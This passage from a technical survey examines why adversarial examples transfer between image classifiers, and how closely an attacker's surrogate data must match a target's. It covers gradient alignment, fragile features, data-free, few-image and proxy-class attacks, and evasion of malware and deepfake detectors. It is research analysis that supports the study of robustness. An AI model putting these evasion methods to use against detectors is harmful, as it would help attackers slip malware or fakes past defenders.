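R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If R is negative, the attack makes the target more confident in the correct label. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

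*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives this derivation. A white-box attacker has R = 1, so R is the share of the white-box effect that transfers. In the worked example with four features, R is about 0.90 for an ℓ2 step, so about 90% of the effect transfers, compared with 78% for FGSM. The ℓ2 figure is higher because the step changes the feature with the wrong sign less than the others.

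If a white-box attack flips the target's label at a budget of ε₀, the transferred attack needs about ε₀/R, where R is the alignment. An alignment of 0.1 therefore requires about ten times the white-box budget, which may still be within the limit if the target is fragile. An alignment of 0.1 is also much larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

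A slight alignment combined with a large perturbation budget may therefore explain why so many of Suya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples transferred even though the gradients were almost at right angles.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues define three quantities that should affect transfer:

- **Size of the target's input gradient:** S = ‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget. Other budgets call for a different norm, such as the sum of absolute values when the budget caps each pixel.
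- **Gradient alignment:** R, as above.
- **Variability of the surrogate's loss:** V = E[L′(x, y)²] − (E[L′(x, y)])², where the average runs over surrogates trained on different samples from the same distribution.

V does not appear in the first-order formula. It is included because the attacker searches for an input that maximizes the surrogate's loss. If that loss changes a lot when the attacker draws another training sample, the maximum they find may be specific to one sample and absent from the target's loss.

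The main experiment used handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST. Demontis and colleagues trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. The surrogates learned from the true labels and the attacker sent no queries, so the attack was fully non-adaptive. The models were linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each had a complex version and a simple one. The simple version usually had stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The attacker could change each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with new splits of the data.

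For every type of model with a usable gradient, the complex version had larger input gradients than the simple one and made more errors under white-box attack. The p-values for the difference in errors were all below 0.01. With ten repetitions and the test used, a p-value that low requires the same result in every repetition. But the size of the input gradients, S, is comparable only between models of the same type. The complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable.

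Across pairs of surrogate and target, alignment measured on the unaltered digits correlated significantly with two outcomes. The first was the similarity between the changes computed on the surrogate and on the target. This correlation is close to guaranteed, because attackers compute both changes from the gradients. The second, more informative outcome was the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under the white-box attack, which R should predict. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the significance suggests, because the pairs reuse the same few models.

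Adversarial examples made on surrogates with a more variable loss transferred less well on average. For every type of model, examples from the simple version transferred better than those from the complex one.

The main findings held on DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. To avoid breaking a malicious app, the attacker could only add features to it, and at most 30.

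A non-adaptive attacker cannot compute S or R, since both require the target's gradient, but can estimate V by retraining the surrogate on different parts of their own data.

Random forests don't fit the first-order account. They have no input gradient, because their output jumps at fixed thresholds, yet the MNIST examples fooled them at small budgets. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in every tree. On DREBIN, where the attack changes only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

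### What happens after the first step

An iterative attack takes many small steps, and the first-order formula applies to each in turn. With steps of length α along the surrogate's gradient, and ignoring the clipping, the target's loss rises by about

ΔL ≈ α · Σₜ ‖g(x̃ₜ)‖₂ · R(x̃ₜ)

The alignment at the original input determines only the first term. The other terms depend on the alignment at inputs the attack has already altered, where it gets worse. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran I-FGSM on ten pairs of networks and compared the gradients of surrogate and target after every step. After some initial steps, the gradients became less and less aligned. All the networks were VGG-19s, so a difference in architecture cannot be the cause.

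To find the cause, Li and colleagues split the gradient into three factors. The first comes from the early layers, and the second comes from the later layers and depends on which of their units are active for the given input. The third is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. For the cross-entropy loss, this is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. They then replaced the surrogate's version of a factor with the target's, which no real attacker could do, and measured how much the transfer improved.

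Replacing either p − y or the pattern of active units improved it markedly. The probabilities mattered more in the first steps, and the active units mattered slightly more at the end. Li and colleagues did not test the early layers because they assumed from previous work that these layers are similar across models.

An invented example shows how the models' probabilities make their gradients diverge. Suppose the labels are "washer", "toaster" and "dryer", and the photograph shows a washing machine. At the start, the surrogate's probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the target's are 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06. The vectors p − y are then (−0.10, 0.06, 0.04) and (−0.10, 0.04, 0.06), with a cosine of 0.97. A few steps later, the surrogate's probabilities are 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03, while the target's are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and the cosine has fallen to 0.82. From then on, the attacker pushes almost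 entirely from "washer" towards "toaster", although "dryer" is the easier error to cause on the target. Li and colleagues suspect that each badly aligned step makes the two models' predictions differ more, which makes the next step worse.

This is probably part of why FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. FGSM uses its whole budget along the gradient at the original image, before the alignment falls.

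### Bounds on transfer

The drift depends on how fast a model's gradient changes as the input changes. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, include this in upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer. They call a model β-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two inputs. A model whose gradient is the same everywhere has β = 0. They count a targeted attack as a transfer if both models classify the original correctly and both give the attacker's chosen label to the altered input. Their upper bound for an ℓ2 budget is

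P(transfer) ≤ (ξ + ξ′) / (ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + R_max)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ and ξ′ are the average losses of the target and the surrogate on ordinary data, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss either model has for the chosen wrong label before the attack. B caps the size of both gradients, and R_max is the highest alignment at any input. The bound holds only for budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive. It rises with the alignment, the gradient size and β.

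Gradient alignment has little effect in this formula. The factor after εB is 2 when the gradients are parallel and 1.71, or 15% less, when they are perpendicular. A change that points halfway between two perpendicular gradients is at 45 degrees to each, so it keeps 71% of its effect on both models. The boundaries of two models can also run arbitrarily close together while crossing at right angles almost everywhere, like two fine zigzags along the same line. Yang and colleagues conclude that perpendicular gradients prevent transfer only if the models are also smooth.

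In experiments on MNIST, a group of models trained only to have perpendicular gradients classified 0% of the images correctly under a PGD attack with a per-pixel budget of 0.1. When the training also enforced smoothness around each image, the group classified 93% correctly. These were white-box attacks on the whole group, so they test transfer only indirectly.

The lower bound is less useful than it looks. For an attack that always fools the surrogate, and models that make no errors on ordinary data, it comes down to

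P(transfer) ≥ 1 − (ε + c′)/(ε + c) − (ε/(ε + c)) · √(2 − 2R_min)

where R_min is the lowest alignment at any input. The terms c′ for the surrogate and c for the target divide a change in loss under the attack by the size of the gradient, with a correction for β. But c′ is the largest such value over all inputs and c is the smallest. If the surrogate is an exact copy of the target, c′ is therefore at least as large as c, and the bound is zero or negative even though every example transfers. The formula shows that better alignment favours transfer, but it doesn't give a success rate that an attacker could count on.

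### Similar weights

The oldest explanation for why separately trained models have aligned gradients comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who argue that neural networks behave almost like linear models because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. On this account, networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. Linear classifiers fitted to different large samples from the same distribution have nearly the same weights, so the networks' gradients align.

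The success of FGSM supports this view, since a single step based on a linear approximation should not work well on a strongly curved loss. On MNIST, FGSM made a maxout network, a more complex type, misclassify 89.4% of the images by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

Later measurements count against the literal version. In many networks, the output is exactly linear within each small region of inputs and changes slope at the region's edges. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more edges than a line in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation, which is a little too strong, since the output's slope might change little along a line that crosses many edges. The falling alignment is harder to reconcile with linearity.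 A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so the alignment between two linear models could not change from step to step.

Near-linearity may also explain transfer between large models less well than transfer between small ones. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial changes on ImageNet models were not closely aligned with the models' weights.

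### Shared regions

Adversarial examples lie in continuous regions rather than at isolated points. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measures how large these regions are and how much the regions of two models overlap.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" looks for perpendicular directions that each fool the model. If the loss is linear and the budget is k times the smallest step that flips the label, there are up to k² such directions, capped at the number of input entries. A budget five times the minimum therefore allows up to 25. On two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, an average of 44 directions per image, out of a possible 784, fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. On two convolutional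 networks, only 2 of 15 directions transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 away from a digit, and another network's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. A change of about 2 was therefore enough to cross both on average, and the attack was allowed a change of up to 5. The boundaries were also close in harmless directions, such as the line from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. When the surrogate was a support vector machine, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, which the researchers attributed to how their support vector machine implementation handled multiple classes.

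Nearby boundaries describe transfer more than they explain it. For simple models Tramèr and colleagues go further and derive it from the data. Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and let d be half the difference between their average inputs. The attack moves every input towards the average of the other class:

x̃ = x − ε · y · d/‖d‖₂

Under natural assumptions about the data, any accurate linear classifier must rely on this direction to some extent. More complex models do too if their internal features roughly preserve the direction, and the theorem then guarantees that the attack succeeds on some inputs. The attacker needs no surrogate for this attack, only enough data to compute two averages.

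The researchers tried it on handwritten 3s and 7s with an ℓ2 budget of 4.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The convolutional network does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, and it was the most resistant. On a version of DREBIN reduced to 1,000 features, changing fewer than 10 features on average lowered accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

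Two accurate but fragile models don't always share their adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering two pixels in the centre of every digit. In a 3, one pixel was positive and the other negative, and in a 7 both had the same sign. Neither pixel reveals the class on its own, so a linear model ignores them. A quadratic model can multiply them, and the sign of the product identifies the class perfectly. A small change to the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model, and a small change from the usual gradient attack fooled the linear one. Neither change fooled the other model, whereas more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred on the unaltered digits. Fooling both models at once required both changes.

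The two models had the same data and nearly the same task, and differed only in what they could learn from it. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset has this property.

### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, also trace the cause to the data, but they argue that models are right to use the patterns the attack exploits. A classifier trained for accuracy uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are faint, and a small change to the image reverses them.

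For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A non-robust feature is a useful feature that fails this second condition for every γ ≥ 0. Two models trained on separate samples from the same distribution will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses the shared features for one model also reverses them for the other.

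To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong. They took an image, say of a dog, and made a small targeted change so that a standard network labelled it "cat". They then added it to the new training set as a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

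| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The strongest evidence is in the last row, where every dog is relabelled "cat" and every other class likewise gets one fixed new label. A network that relied on the visible content would label real dogs "cat" and score close to zero, and guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% must therefore come from the small changes, which evidently contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

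To test the link to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on ordinary photographs after this training, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. This is what the explanation predicts, but the test covered only five architectures and one surrogate.

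Other researchers tested the claim in published replies. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and found that a network cannot learn anything useful from them. So some adversarial examples are quirks of one model. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say it supports their claim, because the examples that fail to transfer also contain no general pattern. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the version with random labels, enough to explain a small part of its accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the accuracy of the version with fixed labels, where the visible information points to the wrong class. Goh also noted that the formal definition includes features that only combine a robust feature with useless noise. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but reply that networks trained on such features would not have done well on ordinary photographs.

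*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, because the features in the altered datasets were extracted from supervised models (models trained on labelled examples). A pattern that only these models pick up may come as much from the training method as from the data. This matters little for the attack if the attacker and the model's owner both use supervised training.

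### Predictions for an attacker who has only the data distribution

All three explanations of alignment predict that a surrogate trained on a fresh sample will work to some extent, but they differ on what would make it fail.

| Explanation | What the two models share | When transfer should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | Nearly the same linear function | One of the models is strongly non-linear |
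| Shared regions | Nearby boundaries and overlapping adversarial regions | The models learn different representations, or the budget barely reaches the surrogate's boundary |
| Fragile features | Faint patterns that predict the label | One of the models does not use the patterns that the attack changes |

An attacker might train a surrogate on photographs of the right objects from a different source, and the surrogate may be just as accurate as the target. The fragile-feature explanation still predicts less transfer if the target relies on faint patterns specific to its own source, such as traces of a certain camera. The similar-weights explanation predicts less transfer only if the new photographs lead to a different linear function. The boundary measurements give no prediction until someone repeats them on the new data.

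Adversarial training provides another test of the fragile-feature explanation, because it teaches a model to avoid fragile features. The explanation predicts that examples from an ordinary surrogate should rarely fool an adversarially trained target, and *RobustBlack* (2024) cites earlier experiments with this result. The simplest version of the explanation also predicts that examples from an adversarially trained surrogate should transfer poorly to an ordinary target, because the surrogate is a poor guide to the target's fragile features. But *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports, from a study of 36 models, that these examples transfer better than those from ordinary surrogates. This may be because ordinary models use robust features too, and a budget of 16/255 is large enough to damage them.

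Theorists have not settled on one explanation. *RobustBlack* lists several others, including one based on how the parts of a perturbation interact and one in which adversarial examples in flat areas of the loss transfer better, though published results on the latter conflict. All these explanations concern averages over many inputs. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will fool an unseen target. An attacker with thousands of inputs to submit can tolerate this, but one with a single malware file and one chance to deliver it cannot tell beforehand whether it will evade detection.

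## How close must the attacker's data be to the target's training data?

An attacker can succeed without any of the target's training images, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 with networks trained on separate parts of MNIST.

Three years later, Papernot and colleagues varied the learning algorithm instead of the data. According to *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they separated transfer within one technique, such as between two logistic regressions, from transfer across techniques, such as from logistic regression to a deep network. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) lists decision trees and support vector machines among the models they paired with neural networks.

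These experiments showed that adversarial examples can transfer between models trained on different data or with different algorithms. They did not measure how much less effective the attack becomes as the surrogate's training data become scarcer or less like the target's.

### Sampling noise and distribution shift

The attacker's data can differ from the owner's in two ways. They may be a different draw from the same distribution, which causes sampling noise, or they may come from a different distribution, which is called distribution shift. For two linear models trained in the same way, the difference in weights splits accordingly:

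w′ − w = (w_D′ − w_D) + e′ − e

Here w and w′ are the weights of the target and the surrogate, w_D and w_D′ are the weights each would have learned from unlimited data from its own source, and e and e′ are the errors from training on a finite sample. The term in brackets is the distribution shift.

The attacker can reduce e′ by collecting more data, but this does not reduce the shift. Suppose that unlimited data from the owner's distribution would give the fourth feature of the worked example a weight of 0.5, and that a surrogate trained on n examples misses this weight by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5/√n. The surrogate then gets the wrong sign 16% of the time with 100 examples, 2% of the time with 400, and practically never with 10,000. But if unlimited data from the attacker's own source would give a weight of −0.4, collecting more of it makes the surrogate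 more likely to get the wrong sign.

The owner's error e depends on which examples the owner happened to collect, so even an attacker with unlimited data from the right distribution would not reproduce it. If the attacker trains on the owner's own examples, then in the linear case e′ equals e and the surrogate is an exact copy of the target. With neural networks, the random starting weights make the copy inexact.

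| What the attacker holds | Sampling noise in the surrogate | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| The target's exact training set | Shared with the target | None |
| A separate sample of similar size | Independent of the target's, similar in size | None |
| A small sample | Large | None |
| The same classes from another source | Depends on the amount of data | Some |
| Different classes | Depends on the amount of data | Usually large |
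| No data | Depends on the model the attacker borrows | Depends on the model the attacker borrows |

### The target's own training set

Most published tests belong in the first row. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) is typical. It used publicly available networks that were all trained on the same ImageNet training set. For each of 15,000 photographs, it chose five random wrong labels as targets, giving 75,000 targeted attacks. It ran these on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, then tested the resulting images on a DenseNet-121.

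They compared several attacks, including a momentum attack and a multi-layer attack they developed. The momentum attack is I-FGSM with a running average of past gradients, and it works on the surrogate's output. It made the DenseNet give a wrong label 44.7% of the time and the chosen label 3.0% of the time. The multi-layer attack trains small extra models to recognise the chosen class from the surrogate's inner layers, then changes the image until it resembles that class in several of those layers. Its best version raised the two rates to 90.9% and 57.9%.

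Inkawhich and colleagues point out that such tests assume an attacker who has the target's training set or has found a public model trained on it. The dozen or so earlier transfer attacks they review had all been tested only this way. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* makes the same complaint about the literature and calls the assumption unrealistic. Neither paper counts how many published tests make this assumption, but the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues and the "pure" black-box attack of Mahmood and colleagues both do.

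If the surrogate is trained on the target's own training set, a high transfer rate shows what an attacker can achieve with no distribution shift and with the same sampling noise as the target. Evidence about a weaker attacker, who lacks that training set, has to come from surrogates trained on other data.

### A separate sample

The cleanest test would compare a surrogate trained on the target's own data with one trained on an equally large fresh sample. In their experiment on handwritten 8s and 9s, Demontis and colleagues tested only a surrogate trained on fresh data. They found that attacks can transfer without any shared training images on an easy two-class problem with simple models.

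The most informative ImageNet numbers come from *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on images from ImageNet's validation set, which the targets had not trained on, and attacked seven targets of other designs. The budget was a generous 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255. The results are given as the targets' accuracy, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

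| Surrogate's training images | Attack | Targets' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No attack | 67.0% |
| 1,000 validation images | PGD on the whole network | 50.3% |
| 1,000 validation images | PGD on the first layer | 26.7% |
| 1,000 validation images | PGD on the first layer, with error correction | 17.4% |
| The targets' 1.2 million training images | PGD on the whole network | 14.3% |
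| The targets' 1.2 million training images | PGD with randomly varied inputs | 9.7% |

With the ordinary attack, training the surrogate on 1,000 new images instead of the targets' own 1.2 million cuts the damage by about two thirds, from 53 percentage points to 17. Sun and colleagues did not train a surrogate on 1,000 of the targets' own images or on 1.2 million new ones, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from having fewer images and how much from no longer sharing the noise in the targets' training data. Having fewer images is the more likely cause, since a ResNet-18 can hardly learn a thousand classes from about one image each.

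Their remedy is to ignore most of the surrogate. The first layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and a network can learn these from few pictures, whereas the later layers need many. So the attacker picks a "guide" image x_g from another class and changes the original x until the surrogate's early layers, written φ, respond to both in much the same way:

x̃ = argmin d(φ(x_g), φ(x′)), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

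where d is a distance and the attacker searches over x′.

The error correction deals with the remaining difference between the two models' early layers. If the target's first layer has the weights W + WA instead of W, then

(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax)

so a slightly different first layer has the same effect as a slightly different input. The attacker doesn't know A, but can require the example to work for the worst small shifts Δ and Δ_g of the two inputs:

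x̃ = argmin over x′ of max over Δ, Δ_g of d(φ(x_g + Δ_g), φ(x′ + Δ))

The result is an adversarial example that should work on a whole range of similar first layers, one of which may be the target's.

The amount of data matters much less with this method. The targets' average accuracy was 39.4% when the surrogate had 2 training images, 29.9% with 10, 23.2% with 100, 17.4% with 1,000 and 14.2% with 10,000. Labels hardly mattered either. A surrogate trained on 1,000 unlabelled images, by learning to match differently altered copies of the same image, lowered accuracy to 18.1%.

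Sun and colleagues' conclusion that 10,000 images are as good as 1.2 million holds only if the attacker with the full dataset uses plain PGD, which is not the best attack available. PGD with randomly varied inputs on the full-data surrogate leaves the targets at 9.7% accuracy, which is 4.5 points lower than the attacker with 10,000 images achieves and almost 8 points lower than the one with 1,000 achieves.

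### Twenty images

An attacker with only a handful of pictures cannot train a useful classifier. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), Li, Guo and Chen trained classifiers on 20 pictures from two classes. The networks memorised the pictures and learned little else. Eight ImageNet target models still classified, on average, 81.3% of the adversarial examples computed on these networks correctly.

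"No-box" is the name for a setting in which the attacker has no access to the model, its training data or its answers, and only a few examples from the same field. For this setting, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and draws an image from the code. In their best version, it learns to draw one fixed picture for each class. With x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾ as the fixed pictures and y as the label, 0 or 1, training minimises the average over the 20 images of

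(1 − y) · ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x⁽⁰⁾‖² + y · ‖Dec(Enc(x)) − x⁽¹⁾‖²

where Enc and Dec are the compressing and the drawing half. To draw the right picture, the network has to tell the classes apart, and because it has to produce a whole image instead of a single label, it memorises less. The attacker then changes an input so that the drawing moves away from the picture for its own class and towards pictures from the other.

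| Surrogate | Training images | Targets' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
| Auto-encoder that redraws its input | 20 | 57.8% |
| Auto-encoder that restores rotated images | 20 | 45.4% |
| Auto-encoder with fixed pictures, 20 drawing halves | 20 | 31.3% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 1.2 million, the targets' own | 36.3% |

The last two rows don't establish that 20 images work better than 1.2 million, because the attacks also differed. The examples from the auto-encoder went through 200 steps of I-FGSM and then 100 steps of a method designed to improve transfer, while the ResNet-50's came from 300 steps of I-FGSM, which transfers poorly from a surrogate of this kind. The budget was again 0.1, which is large enough to hide differences between surrogates. On a commercial service that recognises celebrities, the few-image attack reduced accuracy to 15.4% at a budget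 of 0.1, and a surrogate trained on millions of faces reduced it to 14.3%. At 0.08, the gap was wider, with accuracies of 33.7% and 21.9%.

So the table supports the narrower claim that an attacker with 20 suitable images can do serious damage if the budget is large. The attacker also has to train a separate surrogate for each small group of images, and the group must include the image under attack.

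Sun and colleagues report that their attack lowers the average accuracy of seven targets to 17.4%, compared with 29.3% for this one. The comparison looks unsound because the two papers used different test images, and Sun and colleagues probably copied their numbers for the older attack, which match the published ones to within 0.02 points on every target. One target, SENet, classified only 51.3% of the unaltered images correctly in their test, but 87.0% in the earlier test even under the weakest attack.

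### The same classes from another source

Inkawhich and colleagues built two datasets, A and B, with no training images in common. They grouped ImageNet's fine-grained classes into broader ones, 15 in each dataset. Ten of the broad classes have the same name in both datasets but are made up of different fine-grained classes. For example, "bird" consists of bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies in A, and of house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels in B. An attacker who knows roughly what the target recognises and collects pictures independently might end up with data that differs from the target's in a similar way.

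They then ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet-121 trained on B, using ResNet-50 surrogates with different training sets. The first number in each cell is the share of examples that received any wrong label, and the second is the share that received the label the attacker chose.

| Surrogate's training data | Momentum attack | Multi-layer attack |
|---|---|---|
| B, the target's own images | 33.5% / 21.4% | 81.8% / 78.5% |
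| A, no shared images | 37.8% / 11.7% | 77.0% / 63.1% |
| All of ImageNet, with its 1,000 original classes | 16.4% / 3.3% | 48.8% / 36.3% |

Without shared images, the momentum attack hit the chosen label about half as often, and the multi-layer attack lost about a fifth of its targeted success. The rate of errors of any kind barely changed, and it rose for the momentum attack. The reverse experiment, with a target trained on A, gave the same pattern. An attacker who only wants a wrong label may therefore lose little from a mismatch of this size. However, these errors came from targeted attacks, and an untargeted attack could behave differently.

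The surrogate in the last row was trained on all of the target's training images, plus about a million others, but surprisingly did much worse than the surrogate trained on none of the target's images. It was trained to distinguish a thousand narrow classes, while the target was trained to distinguish fifteen broad ones. In this experiment, training on a similar task mattered more than training on the same images. This is encouraging for a non-adaptive attacker, who may never get the owner's images but can often guess the task.

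The attack succeeds much less often when the surrogate's training data leaves out most of the target's classes. Against a target trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the multi-layer attack produced the chosen label 12.6% of the time with a surrogate trained only on the 15 classes in A, 23.9% with a 20-class surrogate, and 57.9% with a surrogate trained on all 1,000.

The classes in A and B differ, but the photographs come from one collection. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer between different collections. In one test, the attacker trained a small network on 60,000 MNIST digits, and the owner trained the same kind of network on 74 digits from USPS, another set of handwritten digits. The target's accuracy stayed above 80% on FGSM examples computed on the attacker's network, at every budget up to the largest, 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1. This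 suggests that a different source can make transfer weak even when both networks learn the same ten classes. The test had no surrogate trained on USPS for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from the different source and how much from using a single FGSM step.

#### Source, architecture and class balance together

Alecci, Conti and colleagues wanted to test commercial classifiers but realised that they did not know what to train a surrogate on. Their paper, *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, lists three things an attacker may get wrong: the source of the data, the architecture, and the class balance (the proportion of examples in each class). Each can match the target's or not, which makes eight cases.

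They collected photographs for three two-class tasks: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task, they built one dataset from Google and another from Bing. They removed duplicates, checked the pictures by hand, and kept 10,000 per dataset. With three architectures and four levels of balance, this led to about 13,000 tests.

A mismatch in any of the three reduced the attacks' success by a non-negligible amount. A mismatch in class balance, which had received little attention before, could reduce it greatly. Attacks on the minority class also seemed easier than attacks on the majority class. A plausible reason is that a classifier trained mostly on one class tends to assign ambiguous inputs to that class. This would help an attacker who wants a rare kind of input, such as botnet traffic, to pass as the common kind.

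Collecting the two datasets through different search engines creates only a mild distribution shift, since both engines index much of the same web and the same people cleaned both sets by the same rules. Alecci and colleagues admit that this shared cleaning may remove differences that a real attacker would face. Even this mild shift caused a noticeable loss, which is a reason to distrust transfer rates from a shared benchmark.

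A follow-up called DUMBer (2025) applied the scheme to adversarially trained models. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) extended it to deepfake detectors, testing five of them with a budget of 9/255. PGD examples fooled other detectors 89.8% of the time on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos, and 66.7% on Celeb-DF-V2, another such collection. Serrano and colleagues conclude from "cross-dataset" success rates of about 50% and more that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution.

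The experiment does not support this. All the surrogates and targets were trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked faces came from the other collection. A mismatch in training data therefore can't explain the drop in PGD's success on those faces, which fell from 99.6% to 65.1% even when the surrogate was the target itself. The experiment shows how these attacks work on unfamiliar faces, but it didn't test what happens when the attacker trains a detector on different videos.

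### Classes the surrogate has never seen

Suppose the attacker wants the target to label a photograph "large vehicle", but the surrogate wasn't trained on large vehicles. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, a sequel to the work on datasets A and B, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues solve this with a stand-in class, called a proxy. If the surrogate was trained on small vehicles, the attacker alters the image so that the surrogate labels it "small vehicle" and hopes that the target labels it "large vehicle".

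To find good proxies, the attacker sends ordinary pictures from the surrogate's classes to the target and records the labels. If the target labels most pictures of small vehicles "large vehicle", the two classes correspond. Strictly speaking, these queries make the attack adaptive, although the attacker sends no altered images and needs to send the queries only once. Most of the correspondences were obvious, and the researchers think an attentive attacker could often guess them without queries.

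They formed 30 broad classes from ImageNet and divided them in two ways, each giving 15 classes to the surrogates and 15 to the targets. In the easier division, both sides have some dogs, cats and vehicles. In the harder one, all the dogs are on one side and all the cats on the other. Each side had close to 100,000 training images. They attacked six target architectures, using two surrogates at once and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The results below are averages for the multi-layer attack.

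| Division | Proxy on the surrogate | Label wanted from the target | Any wrong label | Wanted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Easier | Lizard | Snake | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Easier | Insect | Beetle | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| Easier | Boat | Large vehicle | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Harder | Train | Large vehicle | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Harder | Dog (spaniel) | House cat | 59.7% | 22.5% |

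Targeted transfer is possible without any shared classes, but it depends heavily on the pair. A strong correspondence on ordinary pictures did not guarantee success, as the boats show. Success also depended on the original picture. When the attacker wanted the label "snake", the attack worked on 84% of the monkey pictures but only 32% of the clothing pictures. The momentum attack did far worse, and its average success rate for the wanted label never exceeded 14%.

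These rates are for the pairs with the strongest correspondence, so they overstate what an attacker with an arbitrary goal could expect. The photographs also all come from ImageNet, though the classes differ, so Inkawhich and colleagues used surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The multi-layer attack caused some error at least 75% of the time for all 20 pairs they tried. It produced the label "campsite" 59.5% of the time with "mountain tent" as the proxy, but "hot spring" only 6.6% of the time with "geyser" as the proxy.

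### No data at all

An attacker without any training data can download a public model. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (Huan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) relies on the fact that developers usually fine-tune a public network trained on ImageNet instead of training an image network from scratch. Fine-tuning means continuing the network's training on their own pictures, and the resulting network tends to keep much of what the public one had learned.

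The attacker runs the image through the public network and changes the image to move the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels as far as possible from their original values. None of those labels has to fit the image. The attacker needs the image but doesn't need to know the target's classes.

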